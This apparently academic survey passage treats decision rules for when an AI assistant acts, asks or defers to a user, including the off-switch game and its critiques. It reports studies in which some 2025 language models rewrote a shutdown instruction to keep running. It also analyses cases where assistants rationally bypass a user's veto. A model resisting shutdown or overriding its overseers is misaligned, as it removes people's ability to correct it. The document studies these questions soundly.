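The upper threshold is an instance of a rule that C. K. Chow developed for machines that read printed characters and published in its best-known form in 1970. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and d for refusing to answer, the machine should answer only when its most probable answer has a probability of at least 1 − d. For the assistant, the penalty is 4 for an unwanted meeting and 0.2 for a question. Dividing both penalties by 4 gives d = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.95.

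Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab applied a similar idea to personal software in a 1994 article on agents that reduce work and information overload. Her agents predicted what the user would do by comparing a new situation with remembered ones, and gave each prediction a confidence. The user set a "tell-me" threshold and a higher "do-it" threshold. The agent acted by itself if its confidence was above the "do-it" threshold, and made a suggestion and waited for approval if its confidence was between the two. One of the agents handled meeting invitations. *Agents*, a set of lecture notes on the article, lists four ways the agents learned: by watching the user, from the user's feedback, from explicit instructions, and by asking other users' agents for advice.

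An earlier program from the same laboratory also scheduled meetings. Kozierok's *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* emphasises users' control over gradual delegation, in which they hand over more tasks as they come to trust the agent. The thresholds served this purpose well, because a nervous user could set the "do-it" threshold very high. But the agent's confidence reflected similarity to past cases and was not guaranteed to match how often it was right, so users had to find suitable settings by experience.

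In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research instead derived the threshold from the benefits and drawbacks of acting. He described LookOut, a program that read an incoming email and estimated the probability that the user would want to open the calendar or schedule an appointment. Its classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the probability, LookOut waited, started a short dialogue, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

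Horvitz assigns a utility to each of four outcomes, in which the program acts or doesn't and the user wants the service or doesn't. Acting has the higher expected utility when the probability that the user wants the service is above L/(L + B), where L is the loss from acting when the user doesn't want the service and B is the benefit from acting when the user does. The same rule set the assistant's threshold at 0.8 when it could only accept or decline. If the program can also ask, and asking reduces utility by c, there are two thresholds, c/B and 1 − c/L, and the program asks when the probability is between them.

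These formulas also show what a designer can change without a better forecast. If the user can easily undo an acceptance, so that an unwanted meeting carries a loss of only 0.5, the threshold for acting falls from 0.95 to 0.6 and the assistant should accept at a probability of 0.73. Horvitz recommends several measures of this kind. When LookOut could not identify the exact time of a meeting, it showed the most relevant week and let the user finish scheduling. If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it after a delay that depended on how likely the user was to want help.

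The losses assigned to each outcome are also estimates. If the loss from an unwanted meeting is 10 instead of 4, the assistant should not act on its own when the probability that the user wants the meeting is below 0.98. The user with five recorded answers has given even less information about these losses than about the acceptance rate.

### Learning to defer

So far, the user has always answered correctly. *Learning to defer* drops that assumption. A system either decides a case itself or hands the whole decision to a person, who may also be wrong. David Madras and colleagues introduced the approach in 2018. In a survey with new experiments, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give its objective as minimising

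E[(1 − r(x)) × ℓ(f(x), y) + r(x) × (ℓ(m(x), y) + c)].

Here f(x) is the system's answer to case x, m(x) is the person's answer, y is the right answer, and ℓ is the loss from an error. The rule r(x) is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it decides, and c is the penalty for involving the person. Training chooses f and r together, so the system can specialise in the cases it decides itself.

The best rule defers when the system's expected loss is greater than the person's expected loss plus c. Chow's rule needs only the system's uncertainty, since it gives refusal a fixed cost. Here, the person's reliability on each case matters just as much. Suppose c is 0.05 and every error costs 1:

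| Invitation | Assistant's error rate | User's error rate | User's error rate plus cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference in eight months | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.43 | Assistant decides |
| Lunch with a former colleague | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.06 | Defer to the user |

The assistant is much less certain about the conference, but the user can't predict that far ahead either, so leaving the decision to the user gains too little to justify the interruption.

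Training the system's confidence and the person's reliability with a common loss, then comparing them, can miss the best combination of f and r even with unlimited data. Lin and colleagues attribute this result to a 2020 paper by Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag. Mozannar and Sontag instead add "defer" to the list of possible answers and train one classifier over the extended list, which recovers the best combination in the limit.

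### Twenty decisions from each person

The deferral rule requires an estimate of how often this person is right on each kind of case. The system usually has few of that person's decisions to learn from, so the small-sample problem also affects this estimate.

*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) addresses the shortage of data per person by learning across people. One shared network reads a few of a person's past decisions, together with the correct answers, and produces a list of numbers that describes that person's strengths. A second network uses this description to predict whether the person would judge a new case correctly. The method treats sufficiently confident predictions as extra training labels, then generates artificial decisions for every person on the full dataset and trains a deferral system on them. The system can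 handle a new person without retraining, by computing their description from a few examples.

In the hardest CIFAR-10 test, the network had to learn each person's behaviour from 20 labelled images, two per category. Ramgolam and colleagues report that systems trained on artificial decisions quickly approached the performance of one trained on everyone's true decisions.

The ten people in this experiment were simulated, and each was always right on eight of the ten categories and always wrong on the other two. Two examples per category, or 20 decisions, are almost enough to identify that whole pattern. Real people make occasional mistakes in every category, so we would learn much less about them from 20 decisions. The method also requires correct answers to compare with each person's decisions, but a personal assistant has no independent record of which meetings the user wanted.

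A person's errors may be predictable enough to correct. If someone always underestimates how long meetings take, the assistant can ask for an estimate and add half an hour. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that must decide whether to pay for an expert's answer while it is still learning how to correct that expert. Such a system can stop asking too early. Its first corrections are poor, so the expert seems not to be worth the fee, and the system never collects the data that would have improved the corrections.

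Their algorithm estimates how much of the early loss could be due to unfinished learning and judges experts more leniently to allow for it. It also starts new experts with a correction learned from all of them, much like a population prior. Under the assumptions of their theorem, the average extra loss per decision, compared with always choosing the best expert and correction, shrinks towards zero. On four test datasets, the algorithm had a lower total loss than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged.

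The algorithm learns the true outcome after every decision, even when it hasn't consulted anyone. That is realistic for weather forecasts. But an assistant that lets an invitation lapse may never find out that the user wanted to accept it, so it would have more trouble escaping the trap.

### Asking for information instead of a decision

Handing a case to the user also discards the system's information about it. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how much this can reduce accuracy. The right answer, out of four, depends on two yes-or-no facts, one available only to the machine and the other only to the person. Each can narrow the answer down to two possibilities and must then guess, so each is right half the time. Accuracy is therefore 1/2 however the system divides the cases between them, whereas a model that receives both facts is always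 right.

The right response to an invitation might depend on whether the user is free, which the assistant can see in the calendar, and whether the subject interests the user. The response could be to accept, propose another time, decline or send a colleague. If the assistant forwards the invitation to a user who doesn't have the calendar to hand, the user has to guess whether they're free. The assistant would do better to ask whether the subject interests the user, then use the answer and the calendar to choose a response.

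Pugnana and colleagues train two models, one that uses only the machine's information and one that also uses the person's contribution. If the person has time for only a fraction of the cases, the best policy is to ask about those where their contribution is expected to reduce the loss most. In experiments on synthetic and real data, when people could provide richer information than a bare decision, this approach did better than learning to defer.

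The argument is sound, but its importance depends on what the user and the system each know. A user who can open the calendar has both facts and will decide correctly alone, though with more effort. The combined model also has to learn what a person's answers imply, and it would have few examples of that from a single user. In a case like the invitation, the developer can avoid this problem by programming the combination directly.

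### Calculating the value of a question with a language model

A program with four possible answers can calculate the value of a question exactly. For an open-ended request such as "book a flight to London", someone has to supply the possible wishes, their probabilities and the likely answers. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model estimate these quantities:

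1. The model assigns a probability to each possible intention of the user.
2. For each candidate question, it estimates how likely each answer would be.
3. It revises its probabilities as if it had received each answer, and the method computes the value of the best action in each case.
4. The method averages these values over the answers, then subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of the question.
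5. If any question has a positive result, the method asks the best one and repeats the process. Otherwise it acts.

The usual alternative is to keep asking until the model's stated confidence reaches a threshold, which ignores the stakes. Dong and colleagues tested both methods on a guessing game with 100 animals, where a correct guess was worth 1, and on diagnosis among 15 diseases, where a correct answer was worth 10. If asking a question lowers the score by 0.05 but raises the chance of a correct answer by two percentage points, the expected gain is 0.02 in the game, which is too little to justify asking, and 0.2 in the diagnosis, which is enough. A single confidence threshold can't make the system stop early in the game and late in the diagnosis.

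They also tested flight recommendations and online shopping with details removed from the customer's request. Over 20 combinations of task, model and cost, their method matched or beat the best alternative 18 times, although they had tuned the alternatives to each setting. The results with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the animals and diseases together were:

| Cost of a question | Best tuned alternative | Its score | Value-of-information method |
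|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

In the bottom row, the method scored almost a full point less than asking nothing. If the model's probabilities were right, this could not happen on average, because each question would be expected to raise the score by more than the penalty for asking it. Chance may explain some of the gap, but more likely the model overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found its probabilities reasonably calibrated for animals and less so for diseases. Such errors do little damage when the penalty is small, but when it is large, the method needs good probabilities to decide when to stop asking.

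The method needs no tuned threshold, but it needs a penalty for each question, measured in the same units as the value of a correct answer. Dong and colleagues chose these penalties themselves and used the same penalty for the tenth question as for the first. They say the next step is to measure how much the questions burden real users.

### Confidence over fifty steps

Many current systems carry out long tasks whose steps depend on one another, such as planning a trip and booking every part of it. Even if the forecast for each step is calibrated, the forecast for the whole task may not be. If each of ten steps succeeds with probability 0.95, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time when the steps are independent and 95% of the time when they all succeed or fail together. An assistant that compares each step with a threshold of 0.95 could therefore go ahead with a task that has a 40%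 chance of failing.

Lin and colleagues tested the confidence of language-model agents on such tasks, using four models and runs of up to 50 steps. At several points in each run, they compared the agent's stated confidence with whether the task eventually succeeded. The stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. Averaging over all the points also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs. However, they warn that fewer runs last that long and that small samples inflate the measured error. This inflation accounted for most of the apparent difference between late and average performance.

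If this holds more widely, asking whenever stated confidence is low would time questions little better than asking at fixed intervals. The experiments used a few configurations, and other ways of estimating confidence may do better. Lin and colleagues describe one that uses features of the whole run. Its developers found it to be calibrated across eight benchmarks.

The risk of failure is also not enough to decide when to ask, so Lin and colleagues argue for estimating how much an intervention would improve the outcome. Suppose two tasks each have a 30% chance of failing. A quick question about dates would remove most of the risk if the agent has not yet bought the ticket, but no question will help if it has already bought a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week. Their approach favours asking before an irreversible step, even if waiting would make the forecast more precise.

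An agent should not ask the user for facts it can look up, such as when the last train leaves, which the user may not know either. But only the user can tell it whether they mind arriving at midnight. Lin and colleagues class this kind of ambiguity in a request as aleatoric, because a better-informed model would still face it. In the terms used here it is reducible, because one answer from the user removes it.

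### HB-PVI

The same reasoning applies to personalisation itself. Before fitting a model to an individual, a service can assess whether the user's labels are worth the effort of collecting them. *HB-PVI* (Olayinka, 2026) studied this decision in a system that recognises everyday activities from smartphones worn on the wrist and in the pocket. The data came from 47 people. For each person, a network trained on the other 46 served as the general model, and the system could request up to ten labelled examples of that person's activities.

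Olayinka compared four ways of using these labels. An adapter adds a small trainable component inside the network, and another method retrains only the last layer. A third does both, and a fourth corrects predictions by comparing them with typical examples. After ten labels, the changes in F1 relative to the general model were:

| Method | Average change | People who gained more than 0.01 | People who lost more than 0.01 |
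|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | +0.0020 | 10.6% | 4.3% |
| Last layer | +0.0004 | 19.1% | 10.6% |
| Adapter and last layer | −0.0045 | 21.3% | 25.5% |
| Typical examples | −0.0027 | 0% | 6.4% |

A hierarchical Bayesian model predicted each person's gain from each method. The system would personalise only if the probability of a gain above 0.01 was at least 90% and the probability of a loss was at most 10%. It would request another label only if the expected improvement in its decision exceeded the penalty for a label, set at 0.001 of F1.

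The system requested no labels and kept the general model for all 47 people. The calculated value of the next label was always zero, because no single label could have changed the decision. Looking only one label ahead can miss the value of several labels together, but considering more labels would not have made personalisation worthwhile on average, because the penalty for ten labels was 0.01, five times the average gain from the adapter.

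The system avoided all harm from personalisation only because its decision rule was conservative enough to refuse everyone. The model was built to represent uncertainty about individuals, but it could not tell who would be harmed. For all four methods, its probabilities of harm had a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of the overall rate of harm (0.269 against 0.229 for the adapter).

Which policy does best also depends on the assumed penalties. Olayinka tried 216 combinations of penalties and thresholds, and the system's policy was the best of those compared in 199 of them (92%). When labels carried no penalty, the share fell to 61%. A fixed penalty of 0.001 of F1 per label is hard to interpret, because the user provides a label once but may benefit from it for years. The longer the user keeps the device, the lower the penalty should be.

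The general model already had an average F1 of 0.904, which left little room for improvement. An earlier study of the same 47 people, which Olayinka cites, started from a weaker general model and raised F1 from 0.880 to 0.926 with six labels per person. It used a different procedure, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. People move in broadly similar ways, but two users can want opposite things from the same invitation, so the case for personalising an assistant is probably stronger than this experiment suggests.

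### When users approve without reading

The value of asking depends on users reading the question. Suppose a user approves a fraction r of requests out of habit and answers the rest correctly. Asking is then worth

p − 4r(1 − p) − 0.2.

At p = 0.73 and r = 0, the expected value of asking is 0.53, as before. If the user approves half of the requests unread, the value falls to 0, so asking is no better than letting the invitation lapse. If the user approves every request unread, asking has the same result as accepting automatically, but also interrupts the user. Asking is the best choice for p between 0.2 and 0.95 when r = 0, but only between 0.73 and 0.90 when r = 0.5.

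Frequent questions probably make users more likely to approve requests without reading them. Under the Beta(6, 4) prior, a user who wants every meeting will see 71 requests before the assistant stops asking, and the right answer to each is yes. A fixed penalty per question, such as the one Dong and colleagues used, doesn't account for how each question affects the reliability of later answers.

Figures from deployed agents fit this concern but don't prove it. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. This could mean that people click without looking or that the approved requests were fine. Anthropic also reported that new users let the agent proceed without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9%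 of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so some had evidently switched from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in.

Asking fewer questions at better times would help. If each interruption carries a penalty of 0.15 and reading each question adds 0.05, five separate questions have a total penalty of 1.0, but five questions in one message have a total of 0.4. The wording may matter as well. "Accept this meeting?" encourages a reflexive answer, while a choice between two times requires the user to look at the options.

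Leaving the decision to the user is no safer when he doesn't read the invitations. The rushed user wanted 30% of his invitations but accepted half of all his invitations without looking, so he ended up in 35 unwanted meetings for every 100 invitations. With the payoffs above, leaving the decisions to him is worth 0.30 − 4 × 0.35 = −1.1 per invitation, which is worse than letting them all lapse. The off-switch game, a model of whether a machine gains by letting a person stop it, similarly depends on how the machine's errors compare with the person's.

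An assistant can't safely act on this comparison using only his clicks, because they don't show how many of the meetings he wants. A service could use later cancellations to estimate how r varies across all its users, then use that distribution as the prior for a new user. This method would underestimate r if people attend unwanted meetings out of politeness.

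## Does uncertainty about a user's wishes give a system reason to accept correction?

So far, the user could always stop the assistant. A more capable system might act before its user can object, or disable its own off switch. A system with a fixed goal has a reason to do this, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes that the system's goal should be to give the user what she wants, and that it should be uncertain what that is. Her decision to stop the system is then evidence about what she wants.

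### The off-switch game

The game concerns one possible action, which is worth U to the person. She knows U, but the system has only a probability distribution over it. The system moves first and has three options:

1. It acts at once, which yields U.
2. It does nothing, which yields 0.
3. It proposes the action and waits. The person either allows it, which yields U, or stops it, which yields 0.

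If the person never makes mistakes, she allows the action when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Waiting therefore yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Whatever U turns out to be, this is at least as good as U and at least as good as 0, so the same is true of the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the best choice the system can make alone. The difference is the value of the information in the person's verdict. If acting has positive expected value, the difference equals P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], the average harm that the person prevents. It is zero only if the system assigns no probability to harm.

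The person must also have a reason for stopping the system. If the system were switched off at random, waiting would be worth some fraction of E[U], which is never more than the value of the better alternative, acting or doing nothing.

### Booking a hotel for Alice

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives numbers for Russell's example of an assistant that considers booking an expensive hotel for a user called Alice. The assistant believes the booking's value is uniformly distributed between −40 and 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant defers to Alice by asking first, she approves with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The gain of 8 comes from avoiding the bookings she would reject, which make up 40% of cases and are worth −20 on average.

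Now suppose an overconfident assistant's belief has the same mean but is uniform between 5 and 15. It still calculates that booking is worth 10. Deferring is also worth 10 by its calculation, because it assigns zero probability to Alice disliking the hotel and rejecting the booking. Any penalty for asking, however small, therefore makes booking outright score higher. If the wider belief is the calibrated one, this assistant gives up 8 per booking on average, before subtracting the penalty for asking, but its own calculation shows no loss.

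Both assistants favour the same hotel and have the same average estimate, so testing which option they prefer would not distinguish them. A calibration check would identify the overconfident assistant, because Alice would dislike 40% of the bookings it was certain she would like.

Exaggerated uncertainty also does harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer whose system receives a noisy observation of what a new customer wants. The designer can make the system more willing to wait by having it treat the observation as noisier than it is, but the system then makes less use of the observation. Customers did best on average when the variance of the system's belief matched that of the correct posterior. Exaggerating the variance caused a larger loss when the system had more actions to choose from.

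### When the person makes mistakes

Alice may misread the proposal or answer in a hurry. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for any pattern of mistakes. If r₊ is the probability that the person decides correctly about a good action and r₋ the probability that she decides correctly about a bad one, deferring is worth

P(U ≥ 0) × r₊ × E[U | U ≥ 0] + P(U < 0) × (1 − r₋) × E[U | U < 0].

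The first term is the benefit from good actions that she allows, and the second is the harm from bad actions that she allows by mistake. As in learning to defer, the person's reliability therefore matters as well as the system's own confidence. If Alice makes mistakes at the same rate q about good and bad hotels, deferring under the wide belief is worth 18 − 26q, which is better than booking outright as long as q is below 31%. The table adds an example from Neth, in which the assistant is 90% sure that Alice will like the hotel:

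| Belief about the booking | Value of booking outright | Value of deferring if Alice never errs | Error rate above which booking is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| Uniform from −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| Uniform from 5 to 15 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The more confident the assistant is that Alice will like the hotel, the fewer mistakes it takes to make her veto worthless.

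People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the person allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, Alice approves 73% of hotels worth 10 to her and 99% of those worth 50. Under the wide belief, she makes the wrong choice about 14% of the time, mostly about hotels that matter little to her. Deferring is then worth 16.5, compared with 14.4 if the same number of mistakes were spread evenly across all hotels. Under the overconfident belief, with the same β, deferring is worth only 7.4, so the assistant books without asking even if asking is free.

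For a bell-curve belief with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the gain from deferring as

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules the choice the system would have made alone. The first term is larger when her probability of allowing an action rises more steeply with its worth. The second is what the system would lose if she overruled it at random. As the system grows more certain of U, the first term shrinks to zero but the second does not, so a sufficiently confident system never defers to a fallible person. This is sometimes right, since a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

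### Listening without obeying

Neth points out that a system may value a person's answer without being willing to obey it. In his example, suppose that Alice's answer is misleading 2% of the time. Deferring is then worth 39.7, slightly less than the 40 from booking outright. Hearing her answer and then deciding for itself can't hurt the assistant, but it wouldn't help Alice, because the assistant would book whatever she said. After a refusal, the probability that she would like the hotel is only 16%, but booking still has a positive expected value because she would gain 45 on average if she liked it and lose 5 if she didn't.

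He also challenges two assumptions about how the system reasons. The first is that it maximises expected utility. Systems that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or that use ranges of probabilities instead of single values, sometimes do better by their own standards if they avoid information, because it might mislead them. The second is that the system is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and any physical system can malfunction, so a system that gives some probability to its own updating going wrong can have reason to refuse even free information.

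These two challenges matter little in the original game. If the person never errs and her verdict takes effect automatically, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives for every possible value of U, so even a very cautious decision rule would favour it. The challenges matter once her answers can mislead, or once the system interprets an answer and makes the final choice itself.

Defenders can reply that a system should not always obey someone who is probably mistaken. Neth accepts this when the system's prior is reasonable. But the game was meant to spare designers from writing down exactly what people want, and he thinks the right prior is presumably just as hard to write down. Like other doubts about priors, this objection is strongest for a new service, which has no user records to test its prior against.

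He also responds to the objection that failures to defer would be rare. He argues that one irreversible mistake could be catastrophic and that misleading answers are common. In an example he takes from Russell, a system carries out a plan to counter climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

### Where does the uncertainty come from?

In the original game, the system's belief is given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) has the system learn it. The person first sends a message made up of her choices between pairs of options. The system fits a Gaussian process to these choices and gets a posterior over how much she values a new option and the status quo. It then switches to the new option, keeps the status quo, or lets her decide. If she chooses without error, deferring is again never worse than the alternatives. If she sometimes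 chooses wrongly, the system defers only if it is uncertain about her utility.

In a simulation of 1,000 people who had each made 30 noisy choices, a system that used only the peak of the posterior never deferred. Systems that used any of three approximations to the full posterior sometimes deferred, with only small differences between the approximations.

The first result follows from the set-up. A system with only a point estimate treats one option as better, so by that estimate, letting a fallible person choose can only add mistakes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, conclude that designers should not estimate utilities with a neural network that gives only point predictions. This doesn't rule out a network that gives a calibrated probability, such as 0.73 that Alice wants the hotel, because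 that probability expresses the uncertainty the system needs in order to have a reason to defer.

The same paper adds a penalty for messages. With that penalty, a system without uncertainty never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes. The paper also considers people who can't rank two options, for example because one is cheaper and the other more comfortable. If the system forces them to choose, they may answer differently on different days and look less reliable than they are, which weakens its reason to defer. Letting people answer that they can't compare the options would avoid this. Both papers assume that the person and the system share the same prior, which the earlier paper acknowledges is unlikely in real applications.

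### What happens when the system has finished learning?

Each answer narrows the system's belief and so reduces the gain from the next answer. For a bell-curve belief with a mean of 10 and a person who never errs, the gain from deferring is 7.6 when the standard deviation is 30, 0.83 when it is 10, and 0.04 when it is 5. If asking lowers the payoff by 0.1, the system stops asking at a standard deviation somewhere between 10 and 5. An article on the website Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The objection is that uncertainty makes a system accept correction only until it has learned all it can from the person.

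If the system has learned the person's wishes correctly, little is lost, because she would rarely want to stop it. But a system that has become certain of something false is dangerous, because its expected gain from a correction would be small. An example is the assistant that treated everything the rushed user accepted as something the user wanted.

The system may also stop deferring while it is still uncertain. Suppose the assistant's belief about the value of booking the hotel remains uniform between −40 and 60, but Alice knows no more about the hotel than it does. She would approve the booking because its average value is 10, so deferring is worth 10, the same as booking without asking. Uncertainty gives a system reason to defer only if the person's decision reflects information that the system lacks.

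Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer a partial reply. Even a system that knew exactly what a person values could lack a fact she knows, such as that her conference has moved to another city. Tastes also change, so a good model of the person would never become completely certain. Both replies require the model to allow for things it has not observed, which a model that assumes fixed tastes and complete information about the world does not do.

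### Two refusals can be enough

In 2017, Smitha Milli and colleagues showed that when people's orders are sometimes mistaken, a robot that infers their preferences can serve them better than one that follows every order literally. But the robot does worse if its model is wrong about what people care about or how rational they are. Milli and colleagues suggest that robots should decide for themselves when to obey, but err on the side of obedience.

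If a system's model is wrong, correction can give it a reason to ignore the person. Suppose an assistant gives each hotel it proposes a 90% chance of being worth 10 to Alice and a 10% chance of being worth −50. It also thinks she is equally likely to be careful, making mistakes 5% of the time, or careless, making them 40% of the time. Booking outright has an expected value of 4 and deferring to her has an expected value of 5.85, so the assistant asks her.

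Alice refuses the first two hotels because they are far from the station, a factor the model omits. According to the model, a careful person would refuse 14% of such proposals and a careless one 42%, so two refusals raise the probability that she is careless from 50% to 90%. Deferring is now worth about 3.9, so the assistant books the third hotel without asking. Both refusals were correct, but the model counted them as evidence against her judgement. If the model had included uncertainty about that 90%, it could have inferred instead that she disliked this kind of hotel.

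### When the system has information that the person lacks

In all these versions, the person can judge the proposal at least as well as the system can. In practice, an assistant may have read documents that its user hasn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues show that such a gap in information can give a system reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person who shares its goals.

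In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant writes code for the task, and only the assistant can tell whether it is legacy code, for version 1.0, or modern code, for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
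|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The user and assistant do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The assistant's uncertainty is perfectly calibrated in both cases. It doesn't ask about legacy code because the user can't tell which kind of code it has written and would block legacy code on version 1.0, where it works.

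Giving the user more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks if the user knows only the first digit of her version number. If she knows the full number, the best policy is to ask about only one of the two types of code. Garber and colleagues also prove that letting the assistant send a few more possible messages can make it defer less often, because better communication may allow a better plan that involves acting alone. If it can communicate everything it has observed, however, there is an optimal plan in which it always defers. The researchers prove only that deference can fall in these two ways, and leave open how common such cases are.

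One could object that nothing has gone wrong, since by definition the best plan gives the user the highest expected payoff. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoff function may leave out things the user cares about, possibly including having a say.

### What would better calibration fix?

Better calibration would fix the overconfident hotel booking, but the system also needs a calibrated estimate of the person's reliability. If the assistant with the wide belief estimates that Alice errs 40% of the time when the true rate is 5%, it calculates a value of 7.6 for deferring and 10 for booking, so it books, even though deferring would have been worth 16.7.

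For dangerous actions, the decision to defer depends on small probabilities that are hard to check. Suppose an action is worth 1 to the user, except in one case in 2,000, when it does harm of 1,000. Acting is then worth about 0.5 on average, and asking first is worth about 0.8 if the question itself reduces the value by 0.2. A system that puts the probability of harm at zero will act without asking. But about 60% of records of 1,000 such decisions would contain no harmful case, so a system could pass a calibration check on its routine decisions and still fail to defer on dangerous ones.

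In the file-deletion game, the assistant has an incentive to act alone because the user can't see which type of code it has written. Showing her the type would remove that incentive, but calibration would not. Calibration also doesn't determine what a system does with its probabilities. The theorem assumes a system that maximises the user's expected utility, and Neth grants that nothing in current AI designs obviously corresponds to such a rule. Benavoli and colleagues describe tests in which language models from 2025 learned that starting their next task would trigger a shutdown, and some rewrote the shutdown instruction so that they could continue. These tests did not measure whether the models were uncertain about what the user wanted.

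For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues instead propose a strict ranking in which obeying an instruction to stop takes priority over any gain from finishing the task. A system with this ranking would accept the instruction even if it were certain about the user's wishes, although they note that such a ranking is hard to learn from people's choices. The ranking would also apply only once someone gives the instruction, so a system that follows it perfectly could still book the wrong hotel before Alice can object.
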